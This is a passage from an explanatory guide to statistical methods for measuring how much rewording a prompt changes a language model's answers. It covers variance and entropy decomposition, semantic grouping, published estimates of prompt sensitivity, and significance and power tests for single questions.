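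Both methods code yes as 1 and no as 0 and fit a linear model that assumes the same sampling noise for every question. The true variance is 0.25 for an evenly split question and 0.09 for one that gets 90% yes. A logistic mixed model instead adds the question, phrasing and interaction effects to the log-odds of yes, and the sampling noise follows from the resulting probability. This model has no separate variance for repeats, so calculating a phrasing share requires a conventional value for the noise, usually π²/3 (about 3.29). The shares from the two kinds of model are therefore not directly comparable. When Messing refitted the general-knowledge results with a logistic model, the share for the prompt terms rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

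The choice of scale also affects the interaction. Suppose a phrasing adds 2 to the log-odds of yes on every question. A question at 50% moves to 88%, but a question at 95% moves only to 99%. A linear model would show an interaction, because the phrasing had a much larger effect on the first question, while a logistic model would show only a general tendency to say yes. A tester who finds a large interaction with a linear model should check that it persists in a logistic one before concluding that the language model's beliefs about particular questions are inconsistent.

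Logistic models work poorly on small samples in which the language model always gives the same answer. The log-odds of a 100% yes rate are infinite, so the result for the three unanimous phrasings in the second worked case would depend heavily on the assumption that phrasing effects are normally distributed. The linear estimate avoids this problem, and its components translate directly into rates of disagreement, so it is better for reporting a phrasing share.

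## Splitting entropy and differences in meaning

To split variance, a tester has to code the answers as numbers. Entropy measures the spread of categories such as "dog", "cat" and "rabbit" without this coding, and it splits into phrasing and sampling parts much as variance does under the law of total variance. With free text, the tester first has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

### Mutual information between phrasing and answer

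The entropy of an answer distribution, in bits, is

H = −Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a) log<sub>2</sub> p(a)

It is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, 1 for an even split between two answers and 2 for an even split among four. If a tester asks V phrasings equally often and pools all the answers, then

H<sub>pooled</sub> = (1/V) Σ<sub>j</sub> H<sub>j</sub> + I

where H<sub>j</sub> is the entropy under phrasing j. The average of the H<sub>j</sub> is the sampling part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between phrasing and answer, which is the average amount by which knowing the phrasing reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is zero only if every phrasing has the same answer distribution.

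Suppose a model answers "Which animal makes the best pet?" with dog half the time and cat half the time, so its answers have an entropy of 1 bit. When asked "What is the best animal to keep as a pet?", it answers dog 50% of the time, cat 25% and rabbit 25%, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average entropy within a phrasing is 1.25 bits. The pooled answers are 50% dog, 37.5% cat and 12.5% rabbit, with an entropy of 1.41 bits. The mutual information between phrasing and answer is the difference, 0.16 bits, or 11% of the pooled entropy.

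For two phrasings, mutual information equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so it is again 0.12 bits for the hot dog questions. That is 13% of their pooled entropy, whereas phrasing accounted for 17% of their variance. A tester should therefore not compare shares of entropy with shares of variance.

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* that the same kind of split exists for any concave measure of spread. A measure is concave if a mixture of distributions always has at least as much spread as the distributions have on average, so the phrasing part cannot be negative. Entropy, variance and the probability that two answers disagree are all concave.

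### The bias from few repeats

A small number of repeats tends to miss rare answers, which makes each phrasing look more settled than it is. The pooled sample is larger and misses fewer of them. The plug-in estimate therefore underestimates the entropy within phrasings by more than the pooled entropy, and the difference appears as mutual information even if the wording has no effect. For r phrasings, s possible answers and n answers in total, Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives an upward bias of approximately

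(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n)

The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

Model A answers yes 70% of the time under every phrasing, so its true mutual information is zero and its entropy is 0.88 bits. With five phrasings and ten repeats of each, the plug-in estimate of mutual information averages 0.06 bits, as the formula predicts. With three repeats of each, it averages 0.25 bits, more than the predicted 0.19. With a single repeat of each, the observed entropy within every phrasing is zero, so all the variation is counted as an effect of phrasing.

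Bâ's correction subtracts the bias, which works well if every phrasing has many repeats but can overshoot badly when there are many possible answers and few repeats. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the same correction to mutual information in other neural networks. Where the data were sparse, the correction averaged 3.7 bits and left an average estimate of −1.2 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Entropy has no unbiased estimator in general (*SENECA*, 2026), so an exact correction is not available. Variance and excess disagreement do have exact corrections, so they are safer measures of a phrasing effect when repeats are scarce.

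### Grouping answers by meaning

If one phrasing always gets "2011" and another always gets "It was in 2011", counting each distinct text as a different answer would give a full bit of mutual information even though the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced as a measure of uncertainty, avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning and taking the entropy of the groups. One way to group answers is to put two together when a separate model judges that each entails the other. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead prompted a language model to group the answers and found that this worked better. To compare phrasings, the tester should pool the answers from all of them before grouping, so that each meaning has the same label for every phrasing.

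Grouping answers by meaning reduces the number of categories but does not remove the small-sample bias. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) finds that the plug-in method underestimates semantic entropy at typical sample sizes. The paper's correction occasionally overshoots when a very rare meaning appears early in the sample.

Open-ended questions can produce so many different answers that mutual information is almost impossible to estimate. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked four models five survey questions, such as one about the respondent's main news source. It collected 200 answers to a fixed prompt and another 200 to paraphrases, each drawn at random from a set of ten. Paraphrasing raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average, while changing the spacing and punctuation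 raised it by only 0.01.

That gain is not the mutual information, because its baseline is the entropy under the original wording, not the average over the paraphrases. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the entropy of answers about the most important problem fell from 4.81 to 4.61 nats. An entropy of 4.61 requires at least 100 different answers, and with about 20 answers per paraphrase, Bâ's formula gives a bias of 2.2 nats, more than twice the average gain. The formula is unreliable with so many different answers. Comparing two samples of 200 avoids much of this bias, since both entropies are underestimated, though not necessarily by the same amount. The study ignored differences in case, punctuation and articles but did not group answers by meaning, so part of the gain may come from new ways of saying the same thing.

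All-or-nothing groups also ignore partial similarity. They treat "extremely high" and "somewhat high" either as the same answer or as no more alike than "high" and "low". Walha and colleagues score the similarity of each pair of answers and calculate entropy from the eigenvalues of the matrix of scores. Identical answers then count as one category, unrelated answers as separate categories, and similar answers as something in between.

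### Splitting the spread of embeddings

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, or a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, use the spread of these points to measure variation in free-text answers. The total covariance of the points is the average covariance within paraphrases plus the covariance of the paraphrase means. Adding up the variances along every dimension turns each of these into a single number:

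U<sub>total</sub> = U<sub>within</sub> + U<sub>between</sub>

The prompt sensitivity ratio is U<sub>between</sub> divided by U<sub>total</sub>. In the experiment, the coordinates came from a graph of how the answers to a question relate to each other, not from a general-purpose embedding model.

Cox and colleagues tested how best to divide a fixed number of answers between paraphrases and repeats. They used the first 1,000 validation questions from each of two factual benchmarks, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered at a temperature of 1, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B at 0.6. They collected 6 or 12 answers per question and ran every experiment five times.

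They then measured how well the total spread predicted errors. They call their score calibration, and it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for 12 answers.

| Paraphrases × repeats | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama chat, TriviaQA | Llama chat, Natural Questions | Llama base, TriviaQA | Llama base, Natural Questions |
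|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 83.5% | 69.2% | 79.2% | 68.1% | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| 2 × 6 | 85.0% | 70.2% | 81.8% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 78.3% |
| 3 × 4 | 86.4% | 70.8% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 88.1% | 78.1% |
| 4 × 3 | 87.4% | 71.1% | 82.5% | 72.9% | 88.1% | 77.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 86.4% | 72.0% | 83.6% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 77.9% |

More paraphrases improved error prediction for GPT-3.5 and the chat model but made little difference for the base model. GPT-3.5's score on TriviaQA rose from 79.0% with six repeats of one phrasing to 84.9% with one answer to each of six paraphrases. On Natural Questions it rose from 66.8% to 69.6%. On both datasets, six answers to different paraphrases did at least as well as twelve repeats of one phrasing. Higher temperatures also improved error prediction, but they reduced accuracy, while paraphrasing did not.

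Six answers predict errors best when each comes from a different paraphrase, but this division is the worst for explaining the errors, because one answer per paraphrase cannot separate the effect of wording from sampling noise.

Cox and colleagues also conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording than the base model. On TriviaQA, the chat model's ratio was 38.0% and the base model's was 34.0% with two paraphrases and six repeats. With six paraphrases and two repeats, the ratios were 53.5% and 52.8%. They compare these ratios with 1/R, where R is the number of repeats per paraphrase, because they expect that value if wording has no effect. This baseline is too high when there are few paraphrases. If wording has no effect, every way of assigning the answers to the V paraphrases is equally likely, and the expected ratio is (V − 1)/(VR − 1). This gives 9% rather than 17% for two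 paraphrases with six repeats, and 45% rather than 50% for six paraphrases with two repeats.

Questions on which all the answers are identical cause a larger problem. To avoid dividing zero by zero, Cox and colleagues add a small constant to the top of the ratio and twice that constant to the bottom, so these questions get a ratio of 50%. If the published figures average these ratios over questions, as the definition suggests, a model that was unaffected by wording and gave unanimous answers on half the questions would score about 30% with two paraphrases. The chat model's higher score with two paraphrases could therefore be due only to more frequent unanimity. With six paraphrases, questions with unanimous answers would pull both models' averages down towards 50%, and the chat model still scored higher, by 0.7 points on TriviaQA and 1.2 on Natural Questions. This is better evidence that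 the chat model is more sensitive to wording, but the difference is small.

### Epistemic or aleatoric

Researchers often divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced by learning more, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity and cannot. Cox and colleagues call the variation between paraphrases epistemic and the variation within them aleatoric. Hou and colleagues split entropy with the same equation but reverse the labels, because they vary the meaning of the question by adding clarifications that each give it a different reading. They call the disagreement between readings aleatoric.

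An example from Walha and colleagues shows why the labels switch. "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could be about a team or a player. A model with perfect knowledge would always answer "the New York Yankees" to the team reading and "Yogi Berra" to the player reading. The mutual information between reading and answer would be 1 bit, with no entropy within either reading. This disagreement comes from the question, and a better model would not remove it. But if a model gave those two answers to two paraphrases that were both about a team, the mutual information would also be 1 bit, and the model would be inconsistent.

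Varying the readings helps detect ambiguous questions. Hou and colleagues tested this on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a benchmark that labels questions as ambiguous or not. GPT-3.5 gave the answers and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. Disagreement between readings averaged 0.67 for ambiguous questions and 0.28 for unambiguous ones. Ranking questions by this disagreement placed a random ambiguous question above a random unambiguous one 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for semantic entropy. Using the benchmark's own clarifications raised this to 89.8%, so much of the remaining error came from the generated clarifications. The 0.28 may also include some of the upward bias from few answers.

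In another experiment, on predicting errors, Hou and colleagues generated rephrasings instead of clarifications. Only the total entropy mattered in that experiment, but if they had split it and kept their labels, they would have called the effect of phrasing aleatoric uncertainty.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, object to Hou and colleagues' use of "aleatoric" because Hou's group also proposes reducing this uncertainty by asking the user what the question means. The criticism is fair if "aleatoric" means irreducible, although the model cannot remove the ambiguity without outside help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what an experimenter can vary. A coin toss, for instance, counts as random until someone can measure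 the coin's motion precisely enough to predict the result.

Naming the source of the variation is clearer. For example, Kweon, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation*, study film and product recommendations and call the mutual information "prompt uncertainty" and the average entropy within prompts "recommendation uncertainty". The names also have to be specific enough. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the aleatoric-epistemic division "too crude" and replace it with four sources: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding process. But their input category covers both ambiguous questions and paraphrases, which is where Cox and colleagues differ from Hou and colleagues.

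The terms "variation between readings", "variation between paraphrases" and "variation between repeats" avoid the confusion. A tester can measure all three by writing several paraphrases of each reading and repeating each paraphrase. The pooled entropy is the sum of three components: the mutual information between reading and answer, the mutual information between paraphrase and answer within each reading, and the average entropy of answers to the same paraphrase. Only the second component measures a phrasing effect.

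## How much variation phrasing explains in published studies

Published estimates of how much of a model's variance comes from the prompt range from under 1% to about half. *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports one of the lowest, 1.1%, from 12,933 answers about 20 brands. The table compares it with estimates from studies described earlier.

| Study | What the variance describes | Prompts compared | Repeats | Prompt share |
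|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | One answer, right or wrong | Typos, padding, added text, paraphrases | 1 | About half for most open models, over 25% for commercial ones |
| Messing, general knowledge | Average accuracy | 4 versions of the prompt | 8 | 2.7% |
| Messing, safety | Average verdict | 5 versions of the judges' instructions | 8 | Under 0.5%, plus 12.4% for prompt-by-judge |
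| Haase and colleagues, originality | One response | 10 prompts for one creative task | 100 | 36.4% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | One response | The same 10 prompts | 100 | 4.2% |
| Żatuchin | Sentiment of one answer | 15 prompts about a brand | 1 for most prompts | 1.1% |

### Single answers and averages

In Brittlebench, a model's prompt variance is high if it answers the same question correctly under some versions of the prompt and incorrectly under others. If p is the model's accuracy and s is the prompt's share of the total variance, two randomly chosen versions give one right and one wrong answer with probability 2 × s × p(1 − p). This probability is 24% for a model with 60% accuracy and a prompt share of one half, but only 4.5% for a model with 90% accuracy and a share of one quarter. The shares alone therefore understate the difference between weak and strong models.

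Messing's 2.7% is a share of the variance of an average score, which depends on how much data goes into the average. For N questions, V phrasings and R repeats of each combination, and leaving out Messing's terms for models and temperatures, that variance is

σ²<sub>q</sub>/N + σ²<sub>j</sub>/V + σ²<sub>qj</sub>/(NV) + σ²<sub>e</sub>/(NVR)

Suppose differences between questions contribute 0.10 to the variance of a single answer, the question-by-phrasing interaction contributes 0.05 and sampling noise contributes 0.05, with no general phrasing effect. The interaction and sampling noise then each make up 25% of that variance. When answers are averaged over Messing's 200 questions, with four phrasings per question and eight repeats per phrasing, the interaction makes up 11% of the variance of the average and sampling noise makes up 1.4%.

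Averaging explains only part of the gap between the two studies. In Messing's results, differences between questions in the same category account for 72.2% of the variance of the average, and the prompt terms for 2.7%. Even when multiplied by four to undo the averaging over phrasings, the interaction variance is at most about 15% of the variance between questions. In Brittlebench, a prompt share of one half means these two variances are equal. The rest of the gap probably comes from Messing's stricter rules for prompt versions and from the models, which were right about 85% of the time.

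The 15% also covers only effects that Messing's three models share. If a wording changes one model's answer to a question but not the other two models' answers, most of that effect goes into an error term. The formula divides this term by 7,200, the number of combinations of question, phrasing, model and temperature. An error term that contributed just 0.2% of the variance of the average would, before that division, still be a tenth as large as the variance between questions. One model could therefore give unstable answers to a fair number of questions even though Messing's prompt share is small.

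On the safety benchmark, three language models judged whether 141 responses from four other models were safe, and the phrasings were versions of the judges' instructions. Wording alone accounted for under 0.5% of the variance of the average verdict, the choice of judge for 43.8%, and the interaction between wording and judge for 12.4%. This happens when a rewording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, so the effects cancel. Reporting only the figure for wording alone would miss phrasing effects in the individual judges.

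### What the score leaves out

Right-or-wrong scoring can miss half of all changes between answers. If a model guesses at random among four options, two of its answers to the same question differ 75% of the time, but one is right and the other wrong only 37.5% of the time.

Guessing also inflates the prompt share when each prompt version is run only once. If a model guesses every time, no question is consistently easier than another, so all of its variance counts as prompt variance, even if the wording has no effect. Romanou and colleagues found prompt shares above one half on MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Messing also used, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suggest that many models are now similarly competent on these benchmarks, so the models differ mainly in how robust they are to wording. For GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation.

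Żatuchin's score misses even more of the differences between answers. A classifier rated each answer's sentiment towards the brand from −1 to 1, and 91.9% scored exactly zero. Two neutral answers would count as identical even if they contradicted each other about the facts, so the low prompt share is weak evidence that the content of the answers was stable.

Haase and colleagues scored the same outputs for originality and for number of ideas. Prompts explained 36.4% of the variance in originality and repeats explained 10.6%, but for the number of ideas, prompts explained 4.2% and repeats 33.7%. One reason is that several of the prompts encouraged originality, while none asked for a particular number of ideas. Another is probably that a response's originality score is the average over all its ideas. The mean number of ideas per response ranged from 11 to 158 across models, so averaging removed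 much of the random variation among ideas.

The effect of a prompt on the number of ideas also depended on the model. When the prompt contained typing errors, the average rose from 66 to 114 for Qwen 3 235B and fell from 216 to 149 for GPT 5.1. The interaction between model and prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance, more than twice the share explained by the prompt alone. For a researcher studying one model, the relevant figure adds these two shares and leaves out differences between models. By that measure, prompts explain about 31% of the variance in the number of ideas within a typical model, and about 82% of the variance in originality.

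### Typos, new instructions and real paraphrases

Much of the variation in these studies comes from changes that are not equivalent phrasings. The next table gives some of Romanou and colleagues' results by type of change. Each figure is the percentage-point drop in accuracy under the most harmful change of that type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
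|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases reduced accuracy little except for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. They counted a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and no necessary information was lost. A language model judged that 99.8% of the sampled cases met this standard, and people checked the riskiest types of change. The standard is reasonable for a test of accuracy, but a version that adds a persona or an emotional appeal can meet it while doing more than rewording the question.

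Paraphrases may have changed answers often even where the average change in the last column is small, because changes in opposite directions can cancel, as in Faghih and colleagues' TruthfulQA results. The variance shares in Brittlebench combine all four types of change, so they don't show how much of the "half" comes from paraphrases.

The ten prompts in Haase and colleagues' study consist of a baseline, five prompting strategies and four minor variations. One strategy, giving the model the persona of the most creative person on the planet, raised average originality from 3.49 to 3.89 on a five-point scale. For the baseline and the minor variations alone, the published means and standard deviations imply that prompts explain a little under half of the variance in originality within a typical model, compared with 82% for all ten prompts.

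Even that may be too high for equivalent phrasings. Haase and colleagues describe the minor variations as on a par with the baseline, but the one meant as a synonymous rewording raised originality in all 12 models, by 0.06 to 0.21 points. The baseline already included a request for original and creative ideas, and the rewording added a request to "go beyond typical uses". The version with typing errors, which added no new request, changed no model's average by more than 0.05 points.

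Żatuchin's 15 prompts are even further from paraphrases. They fall into five groups, on topics such as a brand's reputation, its competitors and the sources of the model's information. Their 1.1% share of the variance comes from differences between questions about a brand, averaged over brands, languages and models. Żatuchin also repeated three of the prompts about five times each and attributed 34.8% of the variance in those answers to repeats and 0.3% to the prompt. The corrected version of the paper, *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, describes these three prompts as different tasks and drops the analysis of repeats.

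Translations are closer to equivalent phrasings than the 15 prompts are. The language of the question explained a much larger share of the variance, though that share depended heavily on including English. The classifier may also score equivalent texts differently in different languages, so the result could reflect the classifier as much as the models.

### Repeats and phrasings at different temperatures

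*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* put ten questions from an international values survey to 12 models. For each model and question, it added the standard deviation across ten repeats to the standard deviation across 30 system prompts (instructions that come before the question). It then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. This noise-to-signal ratio had a median of 0.87 and exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with usable data. The study did not calculate how much of the variation was due to phrasing alone.

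For the open models, the repeats ran at a temperature of 1 and the 30 system prompts at zero, so the sum can count the same variation twice. Suppose a model rates the importance of God on a ten-point scale and is almost evenly split between 7 and 8. With half of the prompts, it has a 52% chance of answering 7, and with the other half, a 52% chance of answering 8. At temperature zero, half of the answers are 7 and half are 8, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the two halves average 7.48 and 7.52, so the prompts contribute a standard deviation of only 0.02, while repeats of one prompt contribute 0.5. Adding 0.5 and 0.5 gives 1.0, twice the total spread of the answers at that temperature. The sum can also be too low, because a temperature of zero doesn't show shifts in probability that leave the most likely answer unchanged.

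Adding standard deviations also gives a higher total than adding variances and taking the square root, and the paper uses it as a cautious upper bound. If the two parts are equal, the alternative gives a ratio 29% lower, so some of the 49 pairs would fall below 1, but the 14 with ratios above 2 would not.

For the commercial models, the methods section gives the providers' default temperatures for every stage in one place and a temperature of zero for the 30 system prompts in another. The paper also reports no sampling noise for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and attributes this to the lack of a seed setting in the provider's interface. But a tester can repeat a call without a seed and see whether the answer changes. If Claude's answers were sampled, some of the variation across prompts is sampling noise.

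This makes the paper's most striking example hard to interpret. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude gave a different number from its first answer under 25 of the other 29 system prompts. The standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so many of the changes must have been small, and repeating the same prompt might have produced some of them.

The question was identical under all 30 system prompts. The prompts varied the tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and the identity the model should adopt, such as an average person or a world citizen. A world citizen might reasonably answer differently from an average person, so a change between those two prompts is not necessarily an inconsistency. Running every prompt ten times at one temperature would separate the effect of the prompts from sampling noise, but would take 300 calls per model and question instead of 40.

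*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* compared repeats and paraphrases using the same images and settings. Squaring its two average standard deviations gives a sampling noise variance that is roughly 3% of the variance across paraphrases. With so little noise, a single call per paraphrase is enough for a good estimate of the average instability in that task.

The upper bounds from Brittlebench may be close to the true values for models with nearly deterministic output. In Xin and colleagues' tests, rounding changed at most 2.5% of final answers. If two runs of the same prompt differed in correctness that often, the variance within prompts would be 0.0125. For a model with 60% accuracy and a prompt share of one half, the prompt variance is 0.12, about ten times as large. If the models sampled their answers, noise could make up much more of the total.

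### Evidence about a single question

Messing's shares apply to benchmark scores. A researcher can use them to judge whether trying more prompts would make an average more precise, but not whether a model has a settled answer to any one question. Żatuchin's shares apply to brand sentiment averaged over very different prompts, and are even weaker evidence about belief.

Brittlebench comes closer to testing consistency because its prompt variance measures changes within each question. A tester could measure consistency directly by using the same method with checked paraphrases and repeats, and scoring which option the model chose instead of whether it was correct. The cultural study already analyzes each model and question separately, as a test of belief must. But its ratio depends on how much the other models disagree, so adding a model could change the ratio for another model whose answers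 stayed the same.

Haase and colleagues' design best separates the effect of prompts from sampling noise. Their task was an open-ended list of uses for a plastic bottle, which has no single answer that a model could hold consistently. The design would suit a study of belief if it used equivalent phrasings of factual or value questions instead.

Even a well-designed study can lose information about single questions when it reports only an average. An average excess disagreement of 10 percentage points between two phrasings, taken over many yes-or-no questions, could arise in at least two ways. The model could have a settled answer to each phrasing of every question, with opposite answers on one question in ten and the same answer on the rest. Or its probability of answering yes could differ by 32 percentage points between the phrasings on every question, in which case it may have no settled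 answer to many of them.

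## Testing whether a rewording changes one answer

To test whether a rewording changes a model's answer to one question, a tester can ask both versions repeatedly and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. If the question has only two possible answers, simple counting is enough. Free-text answers also require a measure of how similar two responses are, and the result can depend heavily on which measure the tester chooses.

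### The null hypothesis and the p-value

The null hypothesis is that the two phrasings have the same answer distribution, so any difference between the two sets of answers is sampling noise. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference statistically significant. The p-value is not the probability that the wording has no effect, because that probability also depends on how common wording effects are.

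The calculation assumes that the repeats are independent and that their number was fixed in advance. A tester who keeps adding repeats until the p-value drops below 5% will find a "significant" difference much more than 5% of the time, even if wording has no effect.

*Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya, Priebe and Helm, 2025) includes a useful control that tests a question against itself. No more than about 5% of these tests should be significant. A higher rate means something other than the wording differs between the two batches of answers, such as the model version.

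### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test suits small numbers of yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model answers yes in 7 of 10 repeats of "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" and in 3 of 10 repeats of "Does a hot dog count as a sandwich?" That makes ten yeses among 20 answers. If wording has no effect, every way of dividing those 20 answers into two groups of ten is equally likely. Of the 184,756 ways to do this, 16,526 put seven or more yeses in the first group, a probability of 8.9%. An equally large gap in the other direction would also count as evidence, so the p-value is twice that, about 0.18. Chance could easily have produced the drop from 70% to 30%.

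A test with three repeats of each phrasing can't reach significance at the 5% level, even when the rewording completely reverses the answer. Model B always answers yes to one virus question and no to the other. With three repeats of each, there are 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three, and two of them separate the yeses from the noes completely, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four repeats of each, it is 2/70, or 0.03.

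With small samples, only a few p-values are possible, so Fisher's test usually gives fewer false positives than a 5% threshold allows. If model A answers each phrasing ten times, with a 70% probability of yes every time, the result is significant only about 1.2% of the time. The test also misses more real differences as a result.

### Several answers or several phrasings

With more than two possible answers or more than two phrasings, the usual choice is the chi-square test. It compares each observed count O with the count E that the tester would expect if every phrasing had the same answer distribution:

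χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose a tester asks each of the two pet questions 20 times. The first gets dog ten times and cat ten times. The second gets dog ten times, cat five times and rabbit five times. The expected counts for each phrasing are 10 dogs, 7.5 cats and 2.5 rabbits. Dogs add nothing to χ², cats add 2.5²/7.5 for each phrasing, and rabbits add 2.5²/2.5 for each, for a total of 6.67. The p-value also depends on the degrees of freedom, which are (phrasings − 1) × (answers − 1). With two phrasings and three answers, there are two degrees of freedom and the p-value is 0.036.

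That p-value comes from a smooth curve that approximates the true distribution of χ². A common rule is to use Fisher's test instead if more than 20% of the expected counts are below five. The rule appears in *DRILS* (2026), a study of tools for analysing changes to software requirements. In the pet example, two of the six expected counts are below five, so the rule calls for Fisher's test, which also works for tables larger than two by two. It gives 0.039, so the approximation made little difference. The difference is larger in the hot dog example, where the chi-square test gives 0.07 and Fisher's test gives 0.18, even though every expected count is exactly five and the rule would allow the chi-square test.

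The chi-square test also applies to the two sets of five phrasings in the section on variance. The counts of 9, 8, 7, 5 and 6 yeses out of ten give a p-value of 0.31, and the counts of 10, 10, 10, 3 and 2 give about 0.000002. Half the expected counts are only three, so these p-values are rough, but neither is near the threshold. For tables too sparse for the chi-square test, *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, estimates the p-value of Fisher's test by random simulation.

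A significant result for five phrasings does not show which of them differ. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) has a similar problem in comparing seven groups (six models and a group of people). It runs one overall test for each task and compares pairs of groups only if that test is significant. It also applies the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons. With this method, each of the three unanimous phrasings in the second set differs significantly from each of the last two, with p-values of about 0.003 or less. The other four pairs do not differ significantly.

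### Permutation tests

A permutation test applies the reasoning behind Fisher's test to any measure of difference. The tester calculates the difference between the two sets of answers, then pools all the answers, shuffles them and deals them into two new groups of the original sizes. The tester recalculates the difference for the new groups and repeats the process many times. If B is the number of shuffles, the p-value is

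p = (1 + number of shuffles with at least the observed difference) / (1 + B)

The added ones count the original arrangement as one of the shuffles, so the p-value is never zero. If the measure is the gap between the two yes rates, this is Fisher's test again. In the hot dog example, about 18% of shuffles will have a gap of at least 40 percentage points. The measure can also be a Jensen-Shannon divergence or a similarity score for free text. Distances are biased upward in small samples, but this needs no separate correction because the bias affects the shuffled groups too.

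In an additional check, *Compared to What?* used a permutation test to see whether changes to medical prompts affected answers more than sampling noise did. It sampled ten answers to each version of 100 cases at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the Jensen-Shannon divergence over the cases. If all 20 answers to a case are the same, every shuffle gives a divergence of zero, so that case provides no evidence for or against an effect. Only 7 to 80 of the 100 cases provided evidence, depending on the model, task and change.

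The result also depends on how noisy the model is. On one task, swapping the patient's gender produced a divergence of about 0.02 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, but the divergence was significant only for the 70B model. The 70B model's answers varied less between repeats, and shuffling them produced an average divergence less than half as large as for the 8B model.

### How many repeats a test needs

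Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when it exists. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives an approximate formula for two proportions. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of repeats of each phrasing is

n = [1.960 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))]² / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

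where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the true probabilities of yes and p̄ is their average. The values 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. For 70% against 50%, the top of the fraction is (1.358 + 0.571)², or 3.72. Dividing by 0.2² gives 93 repeats of each phrasing.

| Probability of yes under the two phrasings | Repeats of each phrasing | With continuity correction |
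|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 23 | 28 |
| 70% and 50% | 93 | 103 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 219 |
| 55% and 45% | 392 | 412 |

The formula treats the observed yes rates as normally distributed, which works well for hundreds of repeats but less well for a few dozen or for rates close to 0 or 100%. Other versions of the formula give slightly different results, and the simplest gives 91, 197 and 389 for the last three rows. The continuity correction accounts for counts being whole numbers, and the last column is a better guide for anyone planning to use Fisher's test.

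The number of repeats needed to detect a shift is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a shift half as large takes about four times as many repeats. A ten-point shift also takes about twice as many repeats around 50% as between 90% and 80%, because evenly split answers are noisier.

The main example from Acharyya and colleagues is a shift of about this size. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. The model answered yes 87.0% of the time when his initials were written without full stops and 94.8% of the time when they were written with them. By the formula, detecting this shift with 80% power takes 213 repeats of each phrasing. Acharyya and colleagues ran 168,700 of each and got a p-value of practically zero, although a user might not care about such a difference. The full stops may not explain the whole shift, because the paper prints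 the second question in two versions, one ending "Was he great?" and the other "Was he a great man?"

### Why a non-significant result does not show consistency

If a test has low power, a non-significant result is likely whether or not the wording has an effect. With ten repeats of each hot dog question, Fisher's test gives a significant result only 25% of the time if the true yes rates are 80% and 40%, and about 5% of the time if they are 70% and 50%. In the second case, a tester who took the other 95% of results as evidence of consistency would be wrong each time, because the true rates differ.

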